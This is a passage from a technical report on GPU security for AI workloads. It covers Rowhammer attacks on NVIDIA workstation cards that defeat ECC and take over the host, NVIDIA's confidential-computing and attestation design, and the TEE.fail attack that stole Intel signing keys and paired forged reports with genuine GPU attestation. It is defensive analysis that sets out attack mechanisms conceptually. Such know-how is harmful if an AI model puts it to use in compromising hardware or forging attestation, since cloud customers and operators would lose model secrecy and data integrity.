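| *GPUHammer* | A6000 | 16 |
| *GeForge* | A6000 | 18 |
| *GPUBreach* | A6000 | 45 |
| *GDDRHammer* | A6000 | 758 |
| *GPUThor* | A4000 | 72,768 |
| *GPUThor* | A4500 | 75,024 |
| *GPUThor* | A6000 | 114,488 |
| *GPUThor* | A5000 | 377,552 |

The A5000's rate of bit flips is not far below the 550,000 per gigabyte of Blacksmith, a leading attack on ordinary DDR4 memory. With ECC off, an attack on the page tables took about one minute, whereas it would have taken almost 22 hours on the A6000 with the *GPUHammer* method.

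Across the four cards, the team found 387 cases of two flips in the same 16 bytes and two cases of three flips, both on the A5000. These numbers are close to what chance would produce. If $N$ flips fall at random among $M$ 16-byte words, about $N^2/2M$ words will have two. The team found about 94,400 flips in the four A5000 banks it tested, which contain $2^{24}$ such words, so about 266 words should have two flips.

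| Card | Double flips expected by chance | Double flips found |
|---|---|---|
| A4000 | 10 | 13 |
| A4500 | 10 | 15 |
| A6000 | 49 | 53 |
| A5000 | 266 | 306 |

The weak cells therefore seem to be spread almost randomly, and double flips are common because there are so many flips. On the A5000, about one damaged word in 300 had more than one wrong bit, compared with one in 28 million for independent errors with a one-in-a-billion chance per bit.

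### Taking over a card with error correction on

The team could test *GPUThor* with ECC enabled only on the A6000, which it owned. The other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that didn't let customers enable ECC. Hammering four banks of the A6000 caused 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, or about one an hour, and one silent error. Press reports often give a rate of one detected error every two hours, which comes from an earlier test on one bank. Lin and colleagues estimate that the A5000 would have one detected error every 20 minutes.

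Each detected error kills every program on the card and forces a reset, so an attacker could keep the card out of use for much of the time. The researchers calculated that the card would be unavailable 22.7% of the time, or about five and a half hours a day, if each recovery took 0.3 hours. It would be unavailable nearly half the time if each recovery took 0.88 hours, as Cui and colleagues measured for servers with A100s. The attack also used up the spare rows that replace faulty memory. Within 18 hours, the A6000 had marked itself as faulty enough to qualify for replacement under NVIDIA's returns policy, so a dishonest owner could use Rowhammer to get a new card for free.

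Even a detected error could lead to a takeover, which is much more serious than a crash, because the A6000 didn't stop at once. For about 10 milliseconds after the alarm, the attacker's program could keep using the damaged data. If the damage was in a page table, the program had time to reach the host's memory and give itself administrator rights, which it kept after the GPU crashed. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in positions that allowed this. The method needs the IOMMU to be off, and the researchers assumed that the attacker had already learned where the operating system stores a particular record.

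The silent error was more useful to an attacker. Three bits had flipped in the same word, the error-correcting code wrongly flipped a fourth, and the card logged a successful repair. Because nothing crashed, the researchers could use the slower *GPUBreach* method to take over the host even with the IOMMU on.

Finding usable errors without triggering alarms took about four days, and the takeover itself took less than two minutes. This shows that ECC can't guarantee protection, but the result comes from one card, and with the IOMMU on, only one silent error made the takeover possible. Other A6000s may have more such errors or none.

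Some press reports make the result sound broader than it was. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) states that both the takeover on all four cards and the 387 double flips occurred with ECC on. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026) similarly confuses the two sets of tests. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) distinguishes them.

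The tests also hint at the layout of NVIDIA's undocumented error-correcting code. The hardware sometimes corrected two flips within the same 32 bytes, which Lin and colleagues take as support for a separate one-byte code on each half. But codes that short would miss some double errors, and the researchers reported no silent errors. The hardware also seemed to apply corrections to words in which it had already detected uncorrectable errors. These words came back with up to 13 wrong bits, and about five on average.

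### What the results mean for data-centre chips

No published attack has flipped bits in the HBM of an NVIDIA GPU. *GPUHammer* found no flips on an A100. *GPUThor* found none on an A30, a smaller data-centre card with HBM2, or on any of the other newer or different cards that the team rented:

- the A10, L4 and L40, which are data-centre cards without HBM;
- workstation cards of the Ada generation;
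- the RTX 4090 and a laptop version of the RTX 3080.

According to CyberInsider (2026), NVIDIA similarly stated in its August 2026 notice that the same attack patterns caused no bit flips on the HBM2e and GDDR6X devices tested.

This is reassuring for owners of those cards, but it doesn't prove that the cards are safe. The researchers hammered only one gigabyte of memory on each of the rented cards, using a method they had developed for the A4000 to A6000. They think the other cards may have a different form of target row refresh, which a new method might evade. Earlier results also support some caution, since *GPUHammer* found two flips per bank on the A6000 and *GPUThor* found more than 14,000 a year later.

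HBM cells are also vulnerable to Rowhammer. Lin and colleagues cite tests in which bits in HBM2 chips began to flip after about 20,000 row openings, which is within the range for ordinary memory. The tests used special laboratory equipment that controlled the memory directly, so they don't show that a program on a GPU could do the same.

The H100's HBM3 and the GDDR7 of the newest consumer cards also correct errors inside the memory chip. Lin and colleagues think this probably hides single flips. That helps the user, but a test that finds no flips may have missed some. Other researchers have already used Rowhammer on DDR5 memory that corrects errors on the chip.

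Large data-centre GPUs have better error containment than the A6000, so a detected error doesn't have to stop other users' programs. But containment can't help with errors the hardware doesn't detect, so *GPUThor* argues that triple flips would still allow a takeover on an A100. The Next Web presented this as an open question about server GPUs. An attacker would first have to produce triple flips on an A100, and nobody has reported any.

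### What operators can do now

In its August 2026 notice, NVIDIA no longer presents ECC as sufficient. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a group that pools computing power for scientific research, NVIDIA now recommends turning on both ECC and the IOMMU, monitoring errors, reviewing who shares each GPU, and using data-centre products where security matters most. A driver update doesn't fully solve the problem, because the weakness is in the memory.

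ECC is still worth turning on. It stopped all the attacks before *GPUThor*, and it turns an attack that takes about a minute on the A6000 into one that needs days of preparation.

According to OSG's summary, NVIDIA advises that a properly configured IOMMU "can block or substantially limit" the demonstrated route to the host. The *GPUThor* results support only the weaker claim, that it can substantially limit the route. *GPUThor* found 27 usable errors on the A6000. Turning on the IOMMU would have ruled out 26 of them as a way into the host, but the remaining one was enough for a takeover. Fixing the driver flaws that *GPUBreach* used would block that route, but the attacker would still control the GPU's memory.

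Operators can also stop untrusted users from sharing a card. EGI SVG's *HIGH risk GPUBreach vulnerability* (2026), a warning to European research-computing sites, recommends this. It is probably the best protection for other customers' data, since an attacker can't corrupt a model that isn't on the card. It costs money, because a GPU that could serve several small users serves only one. It also doesn't protect the host from the card's only user. The takeover with ECC on needed no second user, just an ordinary program on a machine with one GPU. Operators who run strangers' code and researchers who run unfamiliar packages therefore still face that risk.

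Monitoring looks promising because an attacker usually has to hammer a card for a long time before finding a usable error. On a card as weak as the A6000, that should cause far more corrected errors than normal. But Lin and colleagues found two blind spots:

- The counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then mostly stops rising.
- Silent errors don't trigger row remapping, so an operator who watches only for remapped rows will miss them.

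The counter can also help the attacker, because any user of the card can read it. The researchers used it to detect when they had flipped a bit. A few defective cells can also produce a high count, so an operator can't treat every rise as an attack. But if the count jumps while an unfamiliar program is running, the operator should stop the program before investigating, because the final takeover takes less than two minutes, too little time for a person to read a log and decide.

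### What new hardware could do

To defeat a stronger error-correcting code, an attacker would need more flips in the same word. At the A5000's flip rate, chance alone would put three flips in about 48 of the 16-byte words on a full 24-gigabyte card, but four flips in only about 0.07 of them. A code that always detected three flips would therefore leave about a one-in-15 chance that a given card had a word it couldn't protect. That estimate is optimistic, because the team found four times as many triple flips as chance would predict. An improved attack that caused twice as many flips would also produce 16 times as many words with four. The extra check bits would take up memory and perhaps slow the card, and these drawbacks already discourage some users from turning on the present code.

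Preventing the flips would be better. With *refresh management*, the memory controller counts how often programs open rows in each bank. When the count reaches a limit, it pauses further openings to give the memory extra time to refresh threatened rows. The GDDR6, HBM3 and DDR5 standards include this feature, but Hu and colleagues cite evidence that processors with DDR5 don't use it. Some cards with GDDR6X apparently do, and *GPUThor* suggests this as one possible reason it found no flips there. However, *Not so Refreshing* (2025) showed that attackers can use refresh management in graphics memory as a side channel, an indirect way to learn what another program is doing.

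*Per-row activation counting* keeps a separate count for every row, so the memory can refresh a row's neighbours before they lose too much charge. Attackers can't evade it with decoys, because it tracks every row rather than a short list. It addresses the cause of Rowhammer directly, provided that designers set the limit low enough to protect the weakest cells. In 2025, Lin and colleagues knew of no commercial system that used either this or refresh management. Researchers have yet to work out how much most such defences would slow a GPU or how much storage they would need.

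Cryptographic integrity checks are meant to detect bit flips rather than prevent them. The hardware uses a secret key to calculate a short tag from each block of data, stores the tag with the block, and recalculates it on every read. An ordinary error-correcting code follows a fixed public rule, so an attacker can work out which flips will pass the check. With a keyed tag, an attacker who doesn't have the key can only guess, and if the tag is 32 bits long, a changed block would pass about once in four billion attempts. Lin and colleagues expect such checks to prevent their takeover attack, and designers could limit the overhead by protecting only the page tables. The hardware would also have to reject damaged data immediately, since 10 milliseconds was enough for an attack. An attacker could still crash the card by corrupting one block after another.

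## Secure boot, attestation and confidential computing

The operator of a machine can load altered firmware, read the GPU's memory or change a program before it starts. These attacks take less work than Rowhammer and cause no bit errors. A company that rents accelerators in someone else's data centre therefore needs evidence of what software is loaded on them, and a way to stop the operator from reading or changing its model.

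### Five related terms

The safeguards against this rely on hashes and digital signatures. A cryptographic *hash* turns a file of any length into a short number, and changing one bit of the file gives a completely different number. To *sign* a file, its maker combines the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the file and that it hasn't changed since. A *certificate* is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or organisation.

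A *root of trust* is the small part of a chip, fixed at manufacture, that all its later security checks depend on. It usually includes a secret key and the first code the chip runs. Nothing else on the chip can check the root, so users have to trust that the manufacturer built it correctly.

*Secure boot* means that each piece of firmware runs only if it has a valid signature from the manufacturer. But the check happens inside the machine, where a remote customer can't see it. A signature alone also doesn't distinguish the newest version from an old one with a known flaw, because the manufacturer signed both.

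*Measurement* means calculating and recording the hash of a piece of firmware or a group of settings. It doesn't block anything, but two versions of the same firmware have different hashes, so the record identifies exactly what the chip loaded.

*Attestation* makes that record available to outsiders. The chip signs a report of its measurements with a key that depends on the root of trust. A program the customer trusts, called a *verifier*, checks the signature and compares the measurements with expected values.

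A machine with secure boot and attestation could still let its administrator read every customer's data. *Confidential computing* prevents that by isolating the workload while it runs. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) quotes an industry consortium's definition of it as "performing computation in a hardware-based attested Trusted Execution Environment". A trusted execution environment is an isolated area that the operator can't read or alter. Attestation lets customers check that the isolation is on instead of relying on the operator's word.

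### Starting an H100

NVIDIA introduced the first commercial version of confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. It publishes only an outline of the design and keeps most of the firmware secret. Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University worked out many of the details from patents, the open-source parts of the driver, and messages they intercepted between the driver and an H100.

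At the factory, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into fuses on each chip. It also signs a certificate for the matching public key, which lets a verifier check later that the GPU is genuine. To turn on confidential computing, the operator changes a setting stored on the card and resets the GPU.

Three small control processors then start in sequence. According to an NVIDIA engineer whom Gu and colleagues cite, the Foundation Security Processor starts first, followed by the GPU System Processor and then a security processor called SEC2. The Foundation Security Processor's permanent boot code checks its firmware, and some systems have a separate security chip that also checks it.

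The driver supplies the GPU System Processor's firmware in two parts. It puts the first part in ordinary host memory and sends the address to the Foundation Security Processor, along with the hashes, public keys and signatures needed to check the firmware. The Foundation Security Processor copies the firmware, verifies the signature and only then lets it run. The first part then copies the second into the GPU's memory and checks it. Because the GPU checks its own copy, an operator can't alter the firmware it runs by changing the original afterwards.

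It is still uncertain which of the chip's processors handles the switch to confidential mode and the attestation. NVIDIA attributed both to the Foundation Security Processor in a talk, but to SEC2 in its patents. Gu and colleagues infer that SEC2 does both, and add that this makes no difference to security because users have to trust both processors anyway. They couldn't observe how the GPU System Processor starts SEC2. From the driver's code, they infer that on the newer Blackwell chips SEC2 can start the GPU System Processor instead.

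### Closing off the GPU

In confidential mode, most of the GPU's memory becomes a *compute protected region*. A firewall stops the host from reading or writing this region over PCIe. Once a compute engine has used the region, the hardware blocks that engine from accessing any memory outside it. Only engines that encrypt data on the way out can move data to unprotected memory, so a faulty or malicious program on the GPU can't simply copy a model's weights to where the host could read them.

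The firewall also hides most of the GPU's control registers, the small storage locations that hold its settings and status. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading the H100's entire 16-megabyte register space from the host in about 4.2 million four-byte reads. In normal mode, about 8% of the reads returned a nonzero value. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, and only 1,042 locations still showed a value. NVIDIA leaves some registers visible so the operator can manage the GPU, but hasn't published what they do. The researchers called on NVIDIA to explain why each one is necessary.

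Confidential mode also restricts other ways of getting information from the GPU. Data-centre servers contain a management processor that technicians can use remotely even when the main computer is off. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, it can read only basic information about the card's health in this mode. The GPU also disables its hardware debugging port and its performance counters, which could reveal something about a workload from how it uses the chip. Developers who need the counters can use a separate developer mode, which has the same encryption but leaves the counters on.

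### The encrypted session with the host

The GPU can't do this alone, because a customer's data and programs pass through the host to reach it. The host's processor must also support confidential computing, through Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. Either can run a *confidential virtual machine*, a separate software computer whose memory the processor encrypts with a key the operator never has. The customer's software and the GPU driver run inside it.

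When the driver starts, it exchanges messages with the GPU to establish a shared secret. They do this by Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret even if someone records everything they send. From this secret they derive 44 keys:

- six for messages and data between the driver and the GPU System Processor;
- six for data and commands sent to SEC2;
- 32 for the eight copy engines that move data in bulk, with separate keys for each direction and for ordinary and privileged software.

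The processor doesn't let the GPU read the virtual machine's private memory directly. Data therefore pass through a *bounce buffer*, an area of ordinary memory that the virtual machine, the GPU and the operator can all read. The virtual machine puts encrypted data in the buffer, and a copy engine fetches the data and decrypts them into the protected region. Results return the same way. Each message also has a keyed tag, like the ones that could protect memory against Rowhammer, so the receiver rejects any altered message.

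An attacker could still record a valid message and resend it later. To prevent this, both sides count the messages and use the count in the encryption. When the old message arrives again, the receiver's count has increased, so the tag no longer matches.

Gu and colleagues found that this encryption covers the contents of commands and data but leaves some of the surrounding information readable. They couldn't fully observe how CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system, sends programs and data to the GPU, because much of it is closed-source. They saw it fetch the session keys and call standard encryption functions, and they call their account of the rest "reasoned speculation".

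### The signed report

At this point the driver has an encrypted connection to a device that behaves like an H100. The verifier still has to check that the device is a real H100 with the right firmware.

The GPU signs its report with an *attestation key*, which it derives from its fused secret and the hashes of certain firmware. If that firmware changes, the key changes too. The GPU uses its permanent identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key, and three more certificates link the identity key to NVIDIA's root certificate. The driver supplies the root certificate along with the others, but the verifier uses its own copy, so a compromised driver can't substitute a false one. The verifier also checks with an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.

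The report contains 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. It also lists the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the start-up firmware stored on the card. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for those versions and compares them with the measurements. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state. The GPU accepts CUDA programs only after this switch.

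This last step protects only customers who insist on the check, because users can also set the ready state by hand (NVIDIA, 2025). A model owner who doesn't control the virtual machine needs a stronger guarantee.

### Releasing the model's key

The owner can get this guarantee by storing the model encrypted and withholding the key. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a remote service that checks the GPU's report and a report from the host's processor containing measurements of the confidential virtual machine. If both pass, the owner's key service sends the model's decryption key to the virtual machine.

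The virtual machine can then decrypt the weights in its private memory. To send them to the GPU, it encrypts them again with a session key, and a copy engine decrypts them into the protected region. The operator can see the encrypted model on disk and the encrypted traffic in the bounce buffer, but not the unencrypted weights.

Both reports are necessary because the GPU's measurements cover its firmware and settings but not the customer's own code, which starts out in the virtual machine. If the owner checked only the GPU, the operator could pair a genuine H100 with a virtual machine that copies the key and sends it elsewhere.

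### Whether the GPU's memory is encrypted

Sources disagree about whether the system encrypts data in the GPU's own memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) says that data and weights stay encrypted there. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) says that a firewall, rather than encryption, protects the memory.

The H100 protects its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with a firewall rather than encryption. NVIDIA considers the memory safe from common physical tools, such as devices that record the signals on a connection, because it is in the same package as the processor. An attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside, which Gu and colleagues think would be difficult and likely to destroy the chip. NVIDIA says the system isn't meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

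The RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card, has its GDDR7 memory chips on the circuit board, where the connections are easier to reach. NVIDIA states in its August 2025 release notes that this card encrypts the traffic between the GPU and its external memory. Yin and Wang's description therefore doesn't fit this card, although it was one of the two main systems they tested.

The same notes mention no memory encryption for the B200, a Blackwell GPU with HBM, so it probably works like the H100. Speed tests can't settle the question, because dedicated hardware could encrypt memory with little or no slowdown. Some of the confusion may come from NVIDIA's white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur, which refers to keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories" without explaining which GPUs encrypt their memory.

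### From Hopper to Rubin

The first version of the system worked with only one GPU at a time, which is not enough for the largest models. NVIDIA then added a mode for Hopper servers that assigns all eight GPUs, and the four switches that connect them, to one confidential virtual machine. This mode encrypts traffic between the GPUs and the host, but NVIDIA left traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, unencrypted to improve performance. Attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs.

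Blackwell GPUs have circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic as well, but the software took longer to arrive. In August 2025, NVIDIA still allowed only one B200 per confidential virtual machine. A user later reported in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that eight were working together.

Blackwell also lets several customers use confidential computing on the same server. Yin and Wang could divide a server's eight B300 GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight. When they ran two customers at once, with two GPUs each, neither could see the other's GPUs. Data moved between the GPUs in a pair at 510 gigabytes a second, about 45 times as fast as over the encrypted connection to the host. However, customers can't yet use attestation to check the host software that sets up these groups.

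| System | Most GPUs in one protected group | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, original mode | 1 | None |
| Hopper, eight-GPU mode | 8 | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell B200 and B300 | 8 | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted |

The last row covers the newest design, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 NVIDIA CPUs. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the whole rack as one security domain, with protection for "GPU execution, memory, and register states". That wording could mean either a firewall or encryption, so it doesn't establish that Rubin's HBM is encrypted.

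The bounce buffer may also disappear eventually. Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the PCIe link in hardware and access a virtual machine's private memory directly, if the processor supports it too. Gu and colleagues report that Linux gained initial support for this in February 2026, but that NVIDIA's driver used only bounce buffers at the time.

There is little to compare this with among other makers' accelerators, though Gu and colleagues mention research designs for two other types of AI chip. Running the model on an ordinary processor is better documented. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 2 models on Intel server processors, which, unlike the H100, encrypt their main memory. With a small model on one processor, Intel's TDX reduced throughput by 5.5 to 10.7%, compared with 4 to 8% for confidential mode on an H100. Spreading the work over two processors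 increased the loss to between 12 and 24%, partly because the link between them is also encrypted. The processors could still be the cheaper choice for some workloads.

### What confidential mode costs

On Blackwell GPUs, confidential mode barely slows arithmetic. Yin and Wang multiplied large matrices on a B300 at 99.8% of its normal speed, but data moved from the host to the GPU at 11 gigabytes a second instead of 55. How much confidential mode slows a model therefore depends mostly on how often the host and the GPU have to communicate.

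The table shows how much throughput different workloads lost. The B200 results come from Asad and Grunseid, and the B300 results from Yin and Wang.

| Workload | Hardware | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | Four B200s | About 1.5% |
| The same model | Eight B200s | About 3% |
| Qwen3-8B, standard software | One B200 | 34–39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | One B200 | Usually about 1%, at most 6.5% |
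| Training two models of about 40 billion parameters | Eight B200s | 10–13% |
| GPT-OSS-120B at a limited request rate | B300 | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, standard software | B300 | 13.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B, standard software | B300 | 27.6% |

NVIDIA's own results are between these extremes. The company advertises up to 98% of normal performance, but its table for a 397-billion-parameter model on B300s shows losses of 1.0 to 7.5%, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests. All three studies come from companies that sell confidential computing or products based on it. Most of Yin and Wang's figures come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

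The studies agree that the connection to the host is the bottleneck but disagree about which part of it. Asad and Grunseid blame the encrypted commands that start each piece of work on the GPU, which take 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In their test with a nine-billion-parameter model, the software sent about 185 such commands for every step, in which the model generates one token of each answer. That predicts a delay of

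$$185 \times 12.25\ \mu\text{s} \approx 2.27\ \text{ms}$$

per step, and they measured 2.28. Yin and Wang found that these commands didn't explain the slowdown in their test. They traced it to 1,138 small copies from the host to the GPU, which took an average of 1,389 microseconds each instead of 32. Those copies account for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost. The two tests used different GPUs and models, and very different numbers of requests at once, so each explanation may be right for its own case.

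Software changes can recover much of the loss. Standard serving software tries to overlap work by copying one step's results back to the host while the GPU starts the next step. Confidential mode makes these copies wait for each other, so trying to overlap them wastes time. When Yin and Wang turned the overlap off, throughput on the 27-billion-parameter model rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens a second. They put the remaining loss from confidential mode at about 1%, but they compare it with an ordinary GPU that also has the overlap off. Compared with the best ordinary setting, which reaches 4,522 tokens a second, the loss is still 9%.

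Loading a model can be a bigger problem than running it. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B onto a B300 in confidential computing mode with the standard software. Their own loader, which uses several encrypted channels at once, took 8.4 seconds.

When several GPUs work together, encrypting the NVLink connections between them causes a slowdown that software can't remove. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, encryption reduced the speed of large transfers between GPUs by 11 to 18%. Training slows more than most uses because the GPUs must combine their gradients at every step. When models answer questions, the slowdown is greater for long prompts and short answers. On eight B200s, it was about 14% for answers of 256 tokens, but only a few per cent for answers of 2,048.

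### A valid signature on outdated firmware

Suppose a company rents an H100 and will release its model's key only if the card's start-up firmware is version 96.00.D9 or later, the minimum NVIDIA listed for confidential mode in August 2025. The company's verifier receives and checks a report that gives the version as 96.00.61.00.01, an older release that Gu and colleagues had on their test machine.

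| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| The certificates lead to NVIDIA's root certificate | Pass |
| NVIDIA has not revoked any of them | Pass |
| The signature on the report is valid | Pass |
| The GPU is in full confidential mode, not developer mode | Pass |
| The measurements match NVIDIA's values for version 96.00.61.00.01 | Pass |
| The measurements match a version the company accepts | Fail |

The fifth check could mislead because the verifier looks up reference values for whichever firmware version the report contains. Old but genuine firmware therefore matches its own reference values, and a verifier that stopped there would approve the GPU unless NVIDIA had revoked those values. The company needs its own rule about which versions are acceptable.

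The verifier should therefore refuse the key even though the signature is valid, because the signature only adds confidence that the GPU is running the old firmware. Secure boot might not have stopped the old firmware from loading, since NVIDIA signed that version too. The operator should update the firmware and reset the GPU, and the verifier should then request a new report.

A check can fail even if no one has attacked the machine. The operator may have postponed an update, or a legitimate repair may have caused a mismatch, as it did on the Hopper GPUs with disabled memory channels. The verifier can't distinguish these cases from an attack, but it can withhold the key without knowing the cause.

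If the new report passes every check, the company knows that it came from a particular GPU that NVIDIA certified as genuine and that the GPU was in confidential mode. It also knows that the hashes of the GPU's settings and the firmware it loaded matched values the company had chosen to accept. The processor's report supports the same conclusion about the software that started the virtual machine. The hashes identify the software but don't show whether it is any good.

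## Where attestation and isolation stop protecting

A *threat model* describes the attackers a system should withstand and what they can do. A safeguard can work as its maker promised and still not protect a customer who is concerned about an attacker outside the maker's threat model.

NVIDIA's threat model for confidential computing, as Gu and colleagues describe it, assumes an attacker who can control the host's operating system and boot firmware, alter the traffic between the host and the GPU, load different firmware onto the card, or unplug the GPU. The system is meant to keep the customer's data secret and unaltered even then. However, NVIDIA excludes loss of service and sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package.

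The GPU also depends on the host's processor, and Intel's and AMD's threat models additionally exclude attackers who attach a device to the server's memory connections. Researchers often accept similar limits. *PAL\*M* (2026), a proposal for proving facts about how a model was made or used, assumes the H100's hardware is trustworthy and doesn't consider attacks that use memory-bus devices or swapped GPUs.

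Customers may not notice these exclusions. On its developer site, NVIDIA promises that the protected environment blocks infrastructure owners "or anyone with physical access to the servers".

### What has to be true for a report to mean anything

Even if the GPU's and the processor's reports pass every check, the customer still relies on several assumptions that the checks don't test.

| Assumption | What could happen if it is false |
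|---|---|
| The manufacturer built the chip as described and kept its signing keys secret | Fake or sabotaged hardware passes every check |
| The chip's permanent boot code has no exploitable mistake | An attacker runs other firmware before any check happens |
| The GPU's own secret key has never left the chip | Whoever has the key can sign false GPU reports |
| The firmware versions the customer accepts are sound | The report is true, but an attacker breaks in afterwards |
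| The processor's signing key is still secret | An attacker invents a virtual machine that doesn't exist |
| Both reports come from the same machine | A genuine GPU elsewhere vouches for an unprotected one |

The assumption about boot code has failed on another NVIDIA product. In 2018, security researchers published a flaw in the permanent boot code of the Tegra X1, the chip in the Nintendo Switch. It let anyone with physical access to the console run their own code before the signature checks, and no software update could fix the consoles already sold. No comparable flaw in the H100 is publicly known. The last two assumptions in the table failed together in 2025.

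### TEE.fail

*TEE.fail*, published by Chuang, Seto and colleagues in October 2025, describes an attack that uses a device placed between a server's processor and one of its memory modules to record the data passing through. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but this team spent less than $1,000, mostly on second-hand parts. The attack worked on servers with DDR5 memory and recent Intel and AMD processors. The attacker must also control the host's operating system, which a machine's owner already does.

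The processor encrypts what it sends to memory, but an attacker who records this traffic can still identify some values. The encryption is deterministic, so the same value written to the same address always has the same encrypted form. If a location can hold only "yes" or "no", an attacker who has once seen the encrypted form of each can recognise them from then on without the key. This works only for values that the attacker can guess in advance, so it wouldn't directly reveal billions of model weights.

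It was enough to steal a signing key. Intel's attestation depends on a small protected program that signs with a scheme called ECDSA. For each signature, the program picks a secret random number $k$ and uses it, a few bits at a time, to choose entries from a table in memory. The researchers learned the encrypted form of each entry, watched which ones the program fetched, and so recovered $k$. The signature itself consists of two public numbers, $r$ and $s$, where

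$$s = k^{-1}(h + rd) \bmod n.$$

Here $h$ is the hash of the signed message, $n$ is a fixed public number and $d$ is the private key. Someone who knows $k$ can rearrange this to get

$$d = r^{-1}(sk - h) \bmod n,$$

so a single signature gives away the key.

They took the key from a machine that Intel's service rated as fully up to date. With the key, they could sign a valid report for any Intel confidential virtual machine, including one that had never existed.

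The result for AMD was narrower than for Intel, whose attestation keys the researchers stole. On AMD hardware, they extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from software on the host, but the feature doesn't hide that memory from a device on the bus.

Intel made the encryption deterministic when it moved the technology from PCs to servers. The earlier design was safer but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, while the server version can protect a terabyte. Intel told the researchers that no microcode update can change the encryption in existing processors.

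### A genuine report from someone else's GPU

The researchers also defeated NVIDIA's attestation by using a real report from a GPU in a different computer. They did not break the GPU's encryption or extract its key.

Suppose a company releases its model's key to any machine that presents valid reports from an Intel processor and an H100. The company sends a fresh random number that both reports must include, so that nobody can reuse an old report. The attacker forwards this number to an H100 running in confidential mode somewhere else, which signs a genuine report. The attacker then signs a false processor report with the stolen Intel key. Both reports pass the company's checks, so the company releases the model's key to an ordinary computer whose owner can read everything on it.

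The processor's report normally prevents this by showing that the virtual machine is running the expected software, which requests a report only from the GPU it is connected to. Once an attacker can forge the processor's report, nothing else ties the GPU to the machine. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that the GPU's report doesn't give a location.

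Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running software in confidential virtual machines. They ran two applications, one for hosting programming notebooks and one for chatting with a language model, without any hardware protection while still passing NVIDIA's attestation. An operator who did this could read users' data and return false answers. The Hacker News reported at the time that there was no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

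### For whom the exclusion matters

Intel and AMD did not treat the attack as a flaw to fix, because they consider physical attacks of this kind out of scope. Intel states this position in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). NVIDIA acknowledged the findings, according to CyberInsider.

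The researchers don't dispute that the exclusion always existed, but they object that many people use the technology as if it didn't. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with their own server, wherever it is, if it passes attestation. BuilderNet, one of the systems the researchers attacked, assembles blocks of transactions for Ethereum and handles millions of dollars a month. A dishonest operator could have read its secrets and traded ahead of its users undetected.

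For a customer of a large cloud company, the exclusion is fairly reasonable. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres. Confidential computing still protects this customer from a remote intruder or an administrator who never enters the building. But a dishonest technician might not need long, since the post estimates that the attack takes 15 minutes.

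A customer who distrusts the operator of the building is in a much worse position, because the operator has unlimited time with the machine. Such a customer might be a company that runs its model in a competitor's data centre or rents GPUs from strangers. The cost of the equipment won't deter an operator with something to gain. A related attack, Battering RAM, needed a module costing less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, though it works on older DDR4 memory. These attacks are "sophisticated" in the sense that inventing them took skill, but repeating them may take much less.

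### Proving who runs the machine

New processors with better memory encryption would fix the problem, but Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for them. Sakurai instead proposes proving that a machine sits in a building the customer trusts. The organisation that runs the building records each processor's unique identity number and signs a certificate for it. The customer's verifier then checks that the number in the attestation report matches a certificate.

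The additional check would stop an attacker who had stolen a key from a processor at home, because Intel's certificate ties the key to that processor's number, which the trusted organisation never signed. The check took about five milliseconds on Intel systems. The organisation can also cancel a certificate immediately when it sells a machine or discovers a break-in, without waiting for the processor maker.

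Intel and AMD have their own versions. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let an owner sign for its machines in much the same way. AMD can issue a cloud company a special attestation key that identifies the company, but other organisations don't seem to be eligible.

All these schemes assume that the organisation guards its machines and doesn't attack them itself. Sakurai puts attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines out of scope. The certificates can therefore help customers confirm that they are using a cloud company they trust, but can't help those who want hardware protection because they trust no operator.

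### What the host can see without touching the hardware

Some information leaks even if the operator never opens the server. Gu and colleagues tested the six kinds of traffic between an H100 and its confidential virtual machine, and found gaps in the protection of the information surrounding the encrypted data and commands.

| Traffic | What the host could still learn or change |
|---|---|
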